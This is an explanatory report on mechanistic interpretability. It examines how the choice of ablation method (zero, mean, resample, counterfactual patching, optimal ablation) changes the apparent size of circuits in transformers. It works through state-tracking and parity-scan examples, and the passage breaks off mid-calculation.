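# How the choice of ablation method changes the apparent size of distributed circuits

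## What does the size of a circuit mean when a model's state is spread across positions?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Much of the work on language models involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, or of the connections between them, that researchers credit with a given task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. To find one, they use ablation, which means replacing an internal value during a run and checking whether the output changes. If the output hardly changes, they leave the corresponding part out of the circuit.

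Ablation replaces a value inside the model with another, which may be a vector of zeros, an average, the value from an unrelated input, or the value from an input edited in one place. This choice can change the measured size of the circuit, even for the same model and task. To measure how much it changes, we first need to define what circuit size counts, which isn't obvious when the intermediate results of a computation are spread across the whole input.

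### Heads, MLPs and positions

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a residual stream, in which each token position has a running vector equal to the original token vector plus everything the layers have added to it so far.

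Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For position $i$, it computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the stream $x_j at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, weights these vectors by the attention weights $A_{i,j}$, and adds $W_O \sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) processes each position separately and adds its output to the stream there.

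A head uses the same weights at every position but produces a separate output vector at each one. A head that a paper lists as one item therefore produces 100 output vectors on a 100-token input, and an experimenter can replace any one of them and leave the other 99 alone. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much circuit work still uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 components. If a node means a component at a particular position, the model has 15,600 nodes on a 100-token input, plus another 1,200 if one also counts the residual-stream vector after each layer.

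Connections are even more numerous. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can replace a component's output only where it enters one particular later component. Each such connection is called an edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, ignoring positions. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input can receive the token vector and the output of every component in earlier layers, which gives 31,320 edges into heads. The remaining edges are 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output.

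*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) counts each component separately at every position and adds edges from earlier positions to the attention heads that draw on them. This gives the same model an average of about 593,000 edges on sentences no longer than "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Meta's larger model, Llama-3-8B, has an average of about 25.7 million.

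### Size relative to a unit, a metric and a threshold

Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to that of the whole model on the task. Faithfulness is the degree to which the model keeps its behaviour when an experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. Their test uses pairs of inputs. The clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should favour "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet", after which it should favour "is". They run the model on the clean input, but for every edge outside the circuit they substitute the activation from the corrupted run. The input to a component $v$ becomes

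$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge $e$ from component $u$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output in the corrupted run. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean input. With none, it is the ordinary model on the corrupted one.

To say how much behaviour has survived, one needs a number. A common choice is the normalised logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write $\hat y$ for the model's top answer on the clean input $x$ and $\hat y'$ for its top answer on the corrupted input $x'$, and define

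$$\mathrm{LD}(\cdot) = \log p(\hat y \mid \cdot) - \log p(\hat y' \mid \cdot)$$

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}(x';\, h \leftarrow h^{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}$$

Here $h \leftarrow h^{\text{clean}}$ means that the experimenter runs the corrupted input but replaces one or more activations with their values from the clean run. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean input, −2 on the corrupted input and 2 after an activation is restored. Then the NLD is (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.8, which means that restoring the activation recovered four fifths of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

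Hanna and colleagues normalise faithfulness in the same way, as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's performance and $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs. A value near 1 means that an activation carries the information needed for the answer if the experiment restores its clean value in a corrupted run, but that the model can do without the activation if the experiment removes it from a clean run.

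Small changes in the metric also affect a circuit's score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its discoverers had averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed the percentage recovered. When Miller and colleagues instead computed the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the same circuit scored substantially higher.

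The size of a circuit also depends on the threshold for including edges or accepting the circuit as a whole. In one common procedure, the experimenter replaces one edge at a time and keeps it if the metric changes by more than τ. Hanna and colleagues score all the edges, build circuits of fixed sizes from 30 edges upwards, and look for a small one that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. They aim for 1–2% of the edges, which is roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small. A circuit that recovers 80% would fail their test but pass with a threshold of 75%, so a researcher using the lower threshold would report a smaller circuit without having learned anything different about the model. I know of no principled reason to prefer either threshold.

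The measured size of a circuit depends as much on the unit being counted as on the threshold. A researcher who ignores positions adds up each edge's effects over all positions, then includes the edge at every position or at none. Haklay and colleagues point out that the effects of an edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can cancel to nearly zero, and that an edge with a slight effect everywhere can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When they ranked edges with and without this cancellation on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% between rankings on different subsets of the data. On another task, completing a year so that it falls after an earlier one, circuits that distinguish positions matched the faithfulness of position-blind circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. The position-blind circuit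 would still look compact if it were reported as a list of heads.

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to insert, at which positions, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices. They conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit unless one also specifies the ablation and the metric. Here, apparent size means the number of nodes or edges kept under a stated criterion and a stated ablation.

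### Tracking a state by composing permutations

State tracking means computing the current state of something after a sequence of changes. Each state depends on the previous state and the new input: $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) give an example of a model failing at this. They asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses. It answered "lower" to 60 and, two guesses later, "higher" to 70.

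For laboratory work the usual task is permutation composition, which Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, describe as a testbed for the limits of sequence models. The model receives a series of rearrangements and must output the resulting order of the objects. Take three objects in the order ABC and four actions:

- $a_0$, swap the first two: BAC
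- $a_1$, swap the last two: BCA
- $a_2$, swap the first two: CBA
- $a_3$, swap the last two: CAB

The order of the actions matters. With $a_1$ before $a_0$, the objects would be in the order CAB after two steps instead of BCA. But as long as the order is kept, the actions can be grouped in any way. The first two actions together move the first object to the end, and so do the last two. Doing that twice to ABC gives BCA and then CAB, the same answer as before. Li and colleagues chose this task partly because, with five or more objects, a large family of other state-tracking problems reduces to it, including the evaluation of Boolean expressions.

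A transformer could in principle compute the answer in several ways. The obvious way is to have layer 1 combine $a_0$ and $a_1$ at position 1, layer 2 combine the resulting state with $a_2$ at position 2, and so on. Each state is then one position later and one layer deeper than the last, and Mozer and colleagues stress that the model runs out of layers if the sequence is long enough. At one action per layer, a 12-layer model cannot follow 100 actions this way.

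At the other extreme, every position could gather all the actions before it and compute its state in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. This is easy for some tasks. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can find whether a bit has flipped an odd or even number of times by adding up the flips in one attention layer and taking the remainder after division by two in an MLP. Tracking three objects also has a fixed-depth solution. For five objects, Liu and colleagues prove that no fixed-depth solution of reasonable width and precision exists for long sequences, unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same.

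The associative scan lies between these. It exploits the freedom to regroup, an idea from parallel computing that *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) credits to Blelloch's work of 1990 and applies to a recurrent memory. Each layer joins two neighbouring blocks of actions into one, so the span covered doubles. Li and colleagues spell out the rule for every position. Write $B_l(t)$ for the product of actions that the vector at position $t$ holds after layer $l$, starting from the single action $B_0(t) = a_t$. Layer $l$ fetches the block that ends $2^{l-1}$ positions earlier and puts it in front:

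$$B_l(t) = B_{l-1}\!\left(t-2^{l-1}\right) B_{l-1}(t)$$

The result is the product of the last $2^l$ actions. Near the start of the sequence, the block simply begins at $a_0$. For the four actions above, the contents are:

| Position | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a_0$: swap the first two | $a_0$ |
| 1 | $a_0a_1$: first object to the end | $a_0a_1$ |
| 2 | $a_1a_2$: last object to the front | $a_0a_1a_2$: reverse the order |
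| 3 | $a_2a_3$: first object to the end | $a_0a_1a_2a_3$: last object to the front |

Two of these entries, $a_1a_2$ and $a_2a_3$, are rearrangements rather than states. The vector at position 3 after layer 1, for instance, encodes a rearrangement that would apply to any starting order, and it contains no information about the order of the objects just before $a_2$. A block determines the current order only if it reaches back to the beginning.

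In the ideal case, where each layer performs one composition, 12 layers are more than enough for 100 actions, because seven doublings cover 128. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that logarithmic depth suffices for recognising regular languages, a closely related task, but their construction uses four layers per doubling plus five more, or 33 layers for 100 tokens. Trained models can need fewer layers than this. On sequences of 100 steps, Liu and colleagues' best runs reached 100% accuracy with five layers for the three-object group and passed 99% with thirteen layers for the five-object group. Both networks have far fewer layers than actions, so they cannot be processing one action per layer.

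Li and colleagues also describe a mixture, in which the model first computes the parity of the state (whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce) in a fixed number of layers, then uses a scan to compute the rest. Both versions could be called distributed circuits, because their intermediate results sit at many positions and layers instead of in a few components. For example, with 64 actions, the model computes the answer at the last position, 63, by combining the results for two blocks of actions, which end at positions 31 and 63. It computes those results from blocks ending at 15, 31, 47 and 63, and so on back to the individual actions.

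Other positions hold partial results too. In the table, $a_1a_2$ at position 2 isn't used to compute the final answer at position 3, though the model needs it for its output at position 2. Elhage and colleagues note that information added to the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it, so position 1 may still hold $a_0a_1$ long after it has been used at position 3. Replacing that leftover vector can still change the output, depending on how later heads process the replacement. The set of nodes that an ablation test identifies as necessary may therefore depend on the replacement value.

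## What does each ablation remove, and what does it insert?

The later layers process a replacement value like any other, so an ablation can change the output through what it inserts as well as through what it removes. The earlier example with four actions makes both effects easy to follow. In an associative scan, layer 1 leaves the product $a_0a_1$ at position 1. To keep the arithmetic small, let each action be either "swap the first two" or "swap the last two", with equal chances. Half the time the two swaps are the same and cancel out. A quarter of the time they move the first object to the end, and a quarter of the time they move the last object to the front. Suppose also that the residual-stream vector at position 1 is

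$$A(x) = p + e_r$$

where $e_r$ encodes the rearrangement $r$, and $p$ is a part that stays the same for every sequence, such as a marker of the position. Trained models need not store anything this neatly.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses $M_A(x, a)$ for the output of a model $M$ on input $x$ when the experimenter sets component $A$ to the value $a$. The ablations differ only in the choice of $a$.

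### Zeros and averages

Zero ablation computes $M_A(x, 0)$. In the example, it removes $e_r$, but it also removes $p$, which is unrelated to the actions and which later layers may depend on in every run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that we have no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. Zero ablation gave noisy results in the experiments of *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small.

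Zero is a more arbitrary replacement value for some components than for others. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plotted the values of attention neurons (single coordinates of a head's output) in the text model RoBERTa. Most neurons had values distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so zero is close to their average, but a minority had values that peaked elsewhere.

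Mean ablation inserts the average over a reference distribution $D$, usually the set of task inputs. With a separate average for each position $i$, it computes

$$M_A(x, \mu_i), \qquad \mu_i = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}\left[A_i(X')\right]$$

In the example, the inserted value is $\mu_1 = p + \tfrac12 e_{\text{none}} + \tfrac14 e_{\text{end}} + \tfrac14 e_{\text{front}}$, with one $e$ term for each possible product. The average keeps $p$ and anything else that all the reference sequences have in common. For example, two swaps always make an even rearrangement, so if part of the vector encodes parity, that part is the same in all three codes and the average keeps it. Averaging removes the information about which of the three rearrangements occurred.

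A pooled mean averages over positions as well as inputs. After layer 2, positions 0 and 2 hold the product of an odd number of swaps and positions 1 and 3 the product of an even number, so a pooled mean loses the distinction between the two parities. It also blurs the part of $p$ that marks the position. Per-position means can fail when the inputs vary in length. Li and Janson noticed that only one prompt in a dataset may reach the last position, in which case the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation, so they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

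The reference distribution can differ from the task inputs. Most of this work uses indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that has appeared only once, Mary. Experimenters generate the sentences by filling 15 templates with different names, which keeps the grammar fixed.

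Every one of these sentences repeats a name, and an average over them would preserve the fact that a name is repeated, which helps with the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore took its averages over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". It also computed a separate average for each template, to keep the grammatical information constant. If $\pi$ stands for the rule that edits an input, the inserted value is

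$$\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}\left[A(\pi(X'))\right]$$

In the permutation task, $\pi$ could replace the first action with one of the six rearrangements of three objects, chosen at random. The product $a_0a_1$ would then be equally likely to be any of the six, so its average would no longer indicate that the original product was even.

### Values from other inputs

Resample ablation takes the activation from a single other input, drawn independently:

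$$M_A(x, A(X')), \qquad X' \sim D$$

The inserted vectors average to the mean over many draws, but in any one run the later layers receive a complete code for a particular rearrangement. In the example, this is the right rearrangement with probability 3/8. Suppose the original sequence alternates between the two swaps, so that the correct final order is CAB, and the other sequence has moved the last object to the front after two steps. Position 3 combines that rearrangement with $a_2a_3$, which moves the first object to the end, and the output becomes ABC.

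Counterfactual patching also takes its value from one other input, but from an edited version of $x$ itself:

$$M_A(x, A(\pi(x)))$$

Let $\pi$ change only $a_0$, from "swap the first two" to "swap the last two". In the paired run, $a_0$ and $a_1$ cancel out, so the experimenter inserts $p + e_{\text{none}}$ at position 1. The output becomes BCA, the correct answer for the paired sequence. If $\pi$ changes only $a_2$ instead, the vector at position 1 is identical in both runs, so patching it has no effect. An experimenter who used only the second pair would leave position 1 out of the circuit, even though the model can't compute the answer without $a_0a_1$.

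Counterfactual patching leaves unchanged whatever the paired inputs share, and researchers can pair the inputs for one task in several ways. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swap key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". For indirect object identification, they change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes John the right answer. Both sentences contain the same two names and repeat one of them, so patching between them cannot show where the model stores either fact. Sentences with three unrelated names share much less with the original. Li and Janson say they replace the names with random distinct ones, but their printed example turns "Alice and Bob … Alice" into "Charlie and David … Charlie", which still repeats the first name. A component that only signals whether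 the first or second name is repeated would look unimportant under that pair.

Matched pairs also require inputs that line up token by token. "Paris is not a city in" has one more token than "Paris is a city in", so every activation after "is" would come from the wrong word. Li and Janson give another example, which is itself a form of state tracking. Reversing the two instructions in "Make a left turn, then walk forward one block" changes the token at many positions. The permutation task avoids the problem if each action occupies one token and the edit changes a single action.

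The direction of the patch also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes damaging an original run as a test of whether a component is necessary, and repairing an edited run as a test of whether it is sufficient.

Papers define "resample ablation" differently. Miller and colleagues use the term for values from a paired input, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Pochinkov and colleagues resample from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. This report uses the term only for an independent draw from the reference distribution. Another method adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of chosen tokens. Zhang and Nanda use noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

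### The best constant

Mean ablation picks a constant without checking how the model responds to it. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, looks for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\left(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\right)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's. Li and Janson use the KL divergence, which is zero when both models predict the same probabilities. In the permutation task, a single vector would replace $p + e_r$ in every sequence, and the optimisation would look for the vector that does the least damage to the model's answers across all sequences.

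There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation data has not improved for 150 steps. However, its loss measures how well the model predicts the task's text rather than how closely it reproduces its original predictions. A constant could therefore lower this loss by correcting the model's mistakes, but Li and Janson's loss would penalise those corrections.

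For a single neuron, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximate answer that shows how the optimal constant differs from the mean. Let $A_s$ be the neuron's value on example $s$, $g_s$ the slope of the loss at that value and $h_s$ its curvature, that is, how sharply the loss bends as the neuron moves away. If a quadratic curve describes the loss well enough and the total curvature is positive, the best constant is

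$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s A_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

The first term is an average that gives more weight to examples on which the neuron's exact value matters more. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 on half the examples and 4 on the rest, and the loss is three times as curved on the examples with the value 4. The first term is then 3, while the plain mean is 2. The second term is zero with Li and Janson's loss, because the original activation minimizes that loss on its own input, so the slope there is zero. Li and Janson also show that the plain mean is optimal if the rest of the model is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error, but few transformer components come close to meeting the linearity condition.

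| Ablation | Removes | Spares | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything in the activation | Nothing | None |
| Mean, per position | What varies between inputs | What is constant at that position | Task inputs with matching positions |
| Mean, pooled | What varies between inputs or positions | What is constant over both | Task inputs |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | What varies between edited inputs | What the edited inputs have in common | A rule for editing inputs |
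| Resample | What varies between inputs | What is constant over the inputs | One other input per run |
| Counterfactual | What differs within the pair | Everything the pair shares | A matched partner for every input |
| Optimal | What varies between inputs | Whatever a constant can usefully supply | Task inputs and an optimisation run |

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it can depend on the input. Zero, resample and optimal ablation are total. So is mean ablation, even though it preserves $p$, because $p$ is the same for every sequence. Counterfactual patching is partial because the inserted value comes from an edited copy of the input and may reveal useful information about it. Adding Gaussian noise is also partial, because the original value is still in the sum. *Interpretability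 in the Wild* uses a separate average for each template, which is partial because one could identify the sentence's template from the average.

They then separate two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the model would have used, and spoofing is the insertion of false or conflicting information. In one form of spoofing, the later layers process the input as though it were a different one, which is how the resample example above ended in ABC. In the other, the inserted value conflicts with information in the rest of the model. Suppose the actions can be any of the six rearrangements, and one component records the parity of $a_0a_1$ while another holds the full rearrangement. If the experimenter ablates only the component holding the full rearrangement and inserts an odd rearrangement where the parity is even, the later layers receive a combination that no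 sequence produces. This conflict could realistically arise in the models of Li and colleagues that compute parity first.

Suppose the permutation model gives 99% probability to its answer and 0.2% to each of the other five orders. If it lost $a_0a_1$ but made the best possible prediction without it, it would put a little under 50% on one order and about 25% on each of two others. The average KL divergence from its original predictions would be about 1.0 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Resample ablation inserts a wrong rearrangement five times out of eight, and the divergence is about 6.1 nats each time, for an overall average of 3.8. Both cases remove the same information about the input, so the extra 2.8 nats come from the confident wrong answers that the inserted values cause.

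Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can do less damage than the optimal one. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when every input receives the constant $a$, and let $R$ be the value that some total ablation inserts, which may be random. Because $R$ is independent of the input, knowing that $R = a$ does not change which inputs are likely, and the expected loss in that case is just $g(a)$. Averaging over $R$ gives

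$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, R), M(X))\right] = \mathbb{E}_R\left[g(R)\right] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

since an average cannot be lower than the lowest value. The argument doesn't apply to counterfactual patching, where the inserted value depends on the input. It also assumes the same loss throughout and a true minimum, which gradient descent may not find.

This result means that if a researcher tests each component separately in the full model, with the same loss threshold for each method, every component kept under optimal ablation would also be kept under zero, mean or resample ablation. The circuit found with optimal ablation would therefore be the same size or smaller. This is not guaranteed when a search removes components one after another, because each removal changes the model used for the next test.

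Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss under other total ablations to spoofing. They reason that the optimal constant carries no more information about the individual input yet achieves a lower loss, so missing information can't explain the difference. This seems right for the individual input, but the constant can still encode what is typical of the dataset. If $a_0a_1$ cancelled out in 90% of sequences, a constant that encoded "no change" would let the model answer most of them correctly, and the component that computes $a_0a_1$ would look nearly dispensable, even though it would look important on a more varied dataset.

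### One component at a time in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They ablated each of the model's 156 heads and MLPs separately and measured how much the KL divergence rose. They left the first position untouched, because it holds the same padding token for every input and heads may attend to it when no other token gives a strong signal.

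| Ablation | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, inserting the best constant instead of zero reduced the measured loss by almost 90%. Even inserting the mean caused three times as much loss as the best constant. Li and Janson interpret this to mean that most of the importance earlier methods had measured for a component was the effect of the inserted value. They found a similar pattern when they ablated everything outside a circuit.

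Optimal ablation and counterfactual patching give nearly the same loss for the median component, but the mean loss is more than eight times as high under counterfactual patching. For at least half the components, the loss under patching is at most about 13% higher, so the gap in the means must come from the others. These may be the components that carry the names, where a patch supplies the wrong names and the model uses them. If so, the two methods differ mainly on the components that matter most for the task.

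Optimal ablation ranks components in much the same order as counterfactual patching, with a rank correlation of 0.907, while zero ablation, at 0.590, often ranks them differently. The high correlation doesn't show that optimal ablation measures importance correctly. Li and Janson use counterfactual patching as the standard of comparison because they consider it the best of the earlier methods when good pairs exist, but they also argue that it suffers from spoofing and can leak information about the input.

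### Is the best constant a natural activation?

Gradient descent adjusts the constant to lower the loss, and the definition doesn't require the constant to resemble any value the component takes on real inputs. Li and Janson's only restriction is that they optimise a head's constant in the head's own smaller output space, so it cannot change parts of the residual stream that the head never writes to.

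They reply to the wider objection that almost every ablation produces an unnatural combination of activations. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so changing that value alone creates a combination that practically never occurs. They care whether the later layers compute something different as a result. By this standard, an unusual value is harmless if those layers handle it just like the original, and an ordinary value from another input can still be spoofing.

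Pochinkov and colleagues offer some evidence that ordinary values do not always do the least damage. They proposed replacing each neuron's value with its most frequent one, and compared this with other methods on randomly chosen attention neurons. The language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time when intact. With half of these neurons ablated, its accuracy was 51.3% using the most frequent value, 49.7% using the mean and 48.0% using zero. Using values from other inputs, accuracy fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%, and was lower when those inputs were text generated by a language model than when they were random characters or tokens. Yet with 90% of neurons ablated in RoBERTa, accuracy was 6.4% using the most frequent value and 11.2% using zero. Even if each value is common for its own neuron, the neurons may never take those values all at once. The study did not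 test optimised constants, so it can't settle whether those are harmful.

State tracking may be a particularly hard case for a constant. Li and Janson concede that no constant may be a good compromise between inputs if a component carries strong and exact information about the input. A code for one of six rearrangements is that kind of information. The later layers may have learned to read only six separate vectors, in which case the best constant either imitates one of them or produces an untrained response. The ideal loss of 1.0 nats in the permutation example would then be unattainable, and even optimal ablation would overstate how much deletion raises the loss.

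An optimised constant can also make the performance loss from ablation look too small. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated a circuit search on the same copying task and obtained circuits with different edges that performed the same computation. This suggests redundant routes and gives some reason to doubt Li and Janson's argument, though it doesn't show that a constant can activate an unused route.

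Even a constant in the normal range won't remove the same amount of signal from every input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this for neurons that help a model judge statements true or false. For a neuron with the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its edited partner, they assign any replacement value $v$ a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

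A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the signal by setting the neuron halfway between its values on the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose the neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting the neuron's value to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the value past the one it has on the false statement. On the false statement the dose is +2, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. Setting the value to 4 removes the signal for this pair, but if the values for another pair are 9 and 5, the same constant gives doses of −1.5 and +1.5.

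Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation is neutral on average but not for individual pairs. The formula implies that any single constant, even an optimised one, has the same problem unless all pairs have the same midpoint. Their experiments tested single neurons and a choice between two answers. A vector that distinguishes six rearrangements has no single midpoint between an input and its alternatives, so how much of the state a constant removes depends on which two rearrangements one compares.

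## How can one known algorithm yield circuits of different sizes?

If researchers already know how a model computes its answer, any disagreement about the size of its circuit must come from the test. The example below applies several ablations to an idealised scan and counts the nodes each one keeps. The calculation is original to this report and small enough to check by hand.

A model reads eight actions, $a_0$ to $a_7$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and must output their product at the last position. We assume the model uses a scan, though a transformer could solve this parity task without one. As in the four-action example, each layer multiplies the block ending at a position by an earlier block. The earlier block ends one position back in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third.

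A node in this example is the block held at one position at one stage. Eight positions and four stages (the input and the three layers) give 32 such nodes, of which 15 feed the answer:

| Stage | Positions that feed the answer | Actions in each block | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 to 7 | 1 | 8 |
| After layer 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 4 |
| After layer 2 | 3, 7 | 4 | 2 |
| After layer 3 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

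The other 17 help only with the answers at earlier positions.

The heads also need to find the right block to fetch. Suppose eight more nodes, one per position, each supply a marker that is the same for every sequence, and every layer uses these markers to look up the position it needs. If a head finds no match, it fetches nothing and the block at its own position stays unchanged.

The model outputs the sign of the final product and guesses when the product is 0. The loss is the share of sequences on which its output is wrong. A node's relative effect is the loss from ablating that node divided by the loss from replacing all eight actions in the same way. The test ablates one node at a time in a clean run and keeps the node if its relative effect is at least 0.3. This differs from restoring clean values in an edited run.

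### From 23 nodes to three

Under zero ablation, setting any of the 15 blocks to zero makes the final product 0, so the model guesses and is wrong half the time. Setting all eight actions to zero has the same result, so each block has a relative effect of 1. Each of the eight markers also has a relative effect of 1. Without the marker at position 0, the head at position 1 can't find $a_0$, and the answer is wrong whenever $a_0$ is −1, which is half the time. Without the marker at position 3, the last layer can't find the product of the first four actions, and the answer is wrong whenever that product is −1, which is also half the time. The same reasoning applies to the other six markers, so zero ablation keeps 15 + 8 = 23 nodes.

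Mean ablation keeps 15. Each block averages 0, so the blocks receive the same value as under zero ablation, but each marker equals its own average, so ablation doesn't change it. Resample ablation also keeps 15. A block from an independent sequence has the wrong sign half the time, and so does the answer when all eight actions come from that sequence. The markers are the same in both runs, so resampling doesn't change them.

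Mean and resample ablation agree here only because the two actions are equally common. Suppose instead that 90% of actions are +1. The average action is then 0.8, and inserting it gives the wrong sign only when the original action was −1, which is 10% of the time. Replacing all eight actions with their averages makes the model always answer +1, which is wrong for 41.6% of sequences. The relative effect of ablating one action is therefore 0.24, which is below the threshold, so mean ablation keeps only the seven nodes above the input. Resampling one action changes its sign 18% of the time, while resampling all eight changes the answer 48.6% of the time. The relative effect is then 0.37, so resample ablation still keeps all 15 nodes.

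With counterfactual pairs, the edit determines which nodes can show an effect. Suppose every pair differs only in the sign of $a_0$, with both actions again equally common. Only four blocks on the way to the answer contain $a_0$: position 0 in the input, position 1 after layer 1, position 3 after layer 2 and position 7 after layer 3. Patching any of them flips the answer every time, as does replacing the whole input. The other 11 blocks and all the markers are identical in the two runs, so the circuit has four nodes.

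Editing $a_7$ instead also gives four nodes, but all of them are at position 7. A researcher who used only those pairs could conclude that the model does all its computation at the last position.

Editing more actions doesn't always reveal the missing nodes. If each pair flips $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the test finds six nodes: the three actions, $a_2a_3$ after layer 1, the block at position 3 after layer 2, and the answer. It finds $a_0$ and $a_1$ but misses their product, $a_0a_1$, because the two flips cancel there. With an even number of flips, the answer doesn't change, so there is no loss to compare against.

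Now let each pair flip one action at a random position. Patching a block has an effect only if the block contains the flipped action, which happens with probability 1/8 for a single action, 1/4 for a block of two, 1/2 for a block of four and 1 for the answer. At a threshold of 0.3, only three nodes survive. The same calculation for 64 actions and six layers gives:

| Ablation | Nodes kept, 8 actions | Nodes kept, 64 actions |
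|---|---|---|
| Zero | 23 | 191 |
| Mean or resample | 15 | 127 |
| Counterfactual, first action edited | 4 | 7 |
| Counterfactual, one random action edited | 3 | 3 |

The apparent size grows in proportion to sequence length under the first two tests, logarithmically under the third, and not at all under the fourth. Someone who ran only the fourth test might conclude that the model uses the same number of nodes for any sequence.

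### What a lower threshold can recover

In the random-edit test, lowering the threshold to 0.2 brings back the four blocks of two actions, for a total of seven nodes. A threshold of 1/8 or less brings back all 15. With 64 actions, the threshold would have to be 1/64 or less, and on a real model an effect that small might be hard to tell from noise. One can also run a separate test for each edited position and combine the results. Each test finds a path of four nodes, and the eight paths together cover all 15.

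Lowering the threshold doesn't recover the missing nodes if every pair edits $a_0$, because those nodes then have no effect. It also doesn't recover the markers under any test that leaves them unchanged.

The amount of editing matters too. Suppose the experimenter flips each action independently with probability $q$. A block of $n$ actions changes sign if it contains an odd number of flips, which gives it a relative effect of

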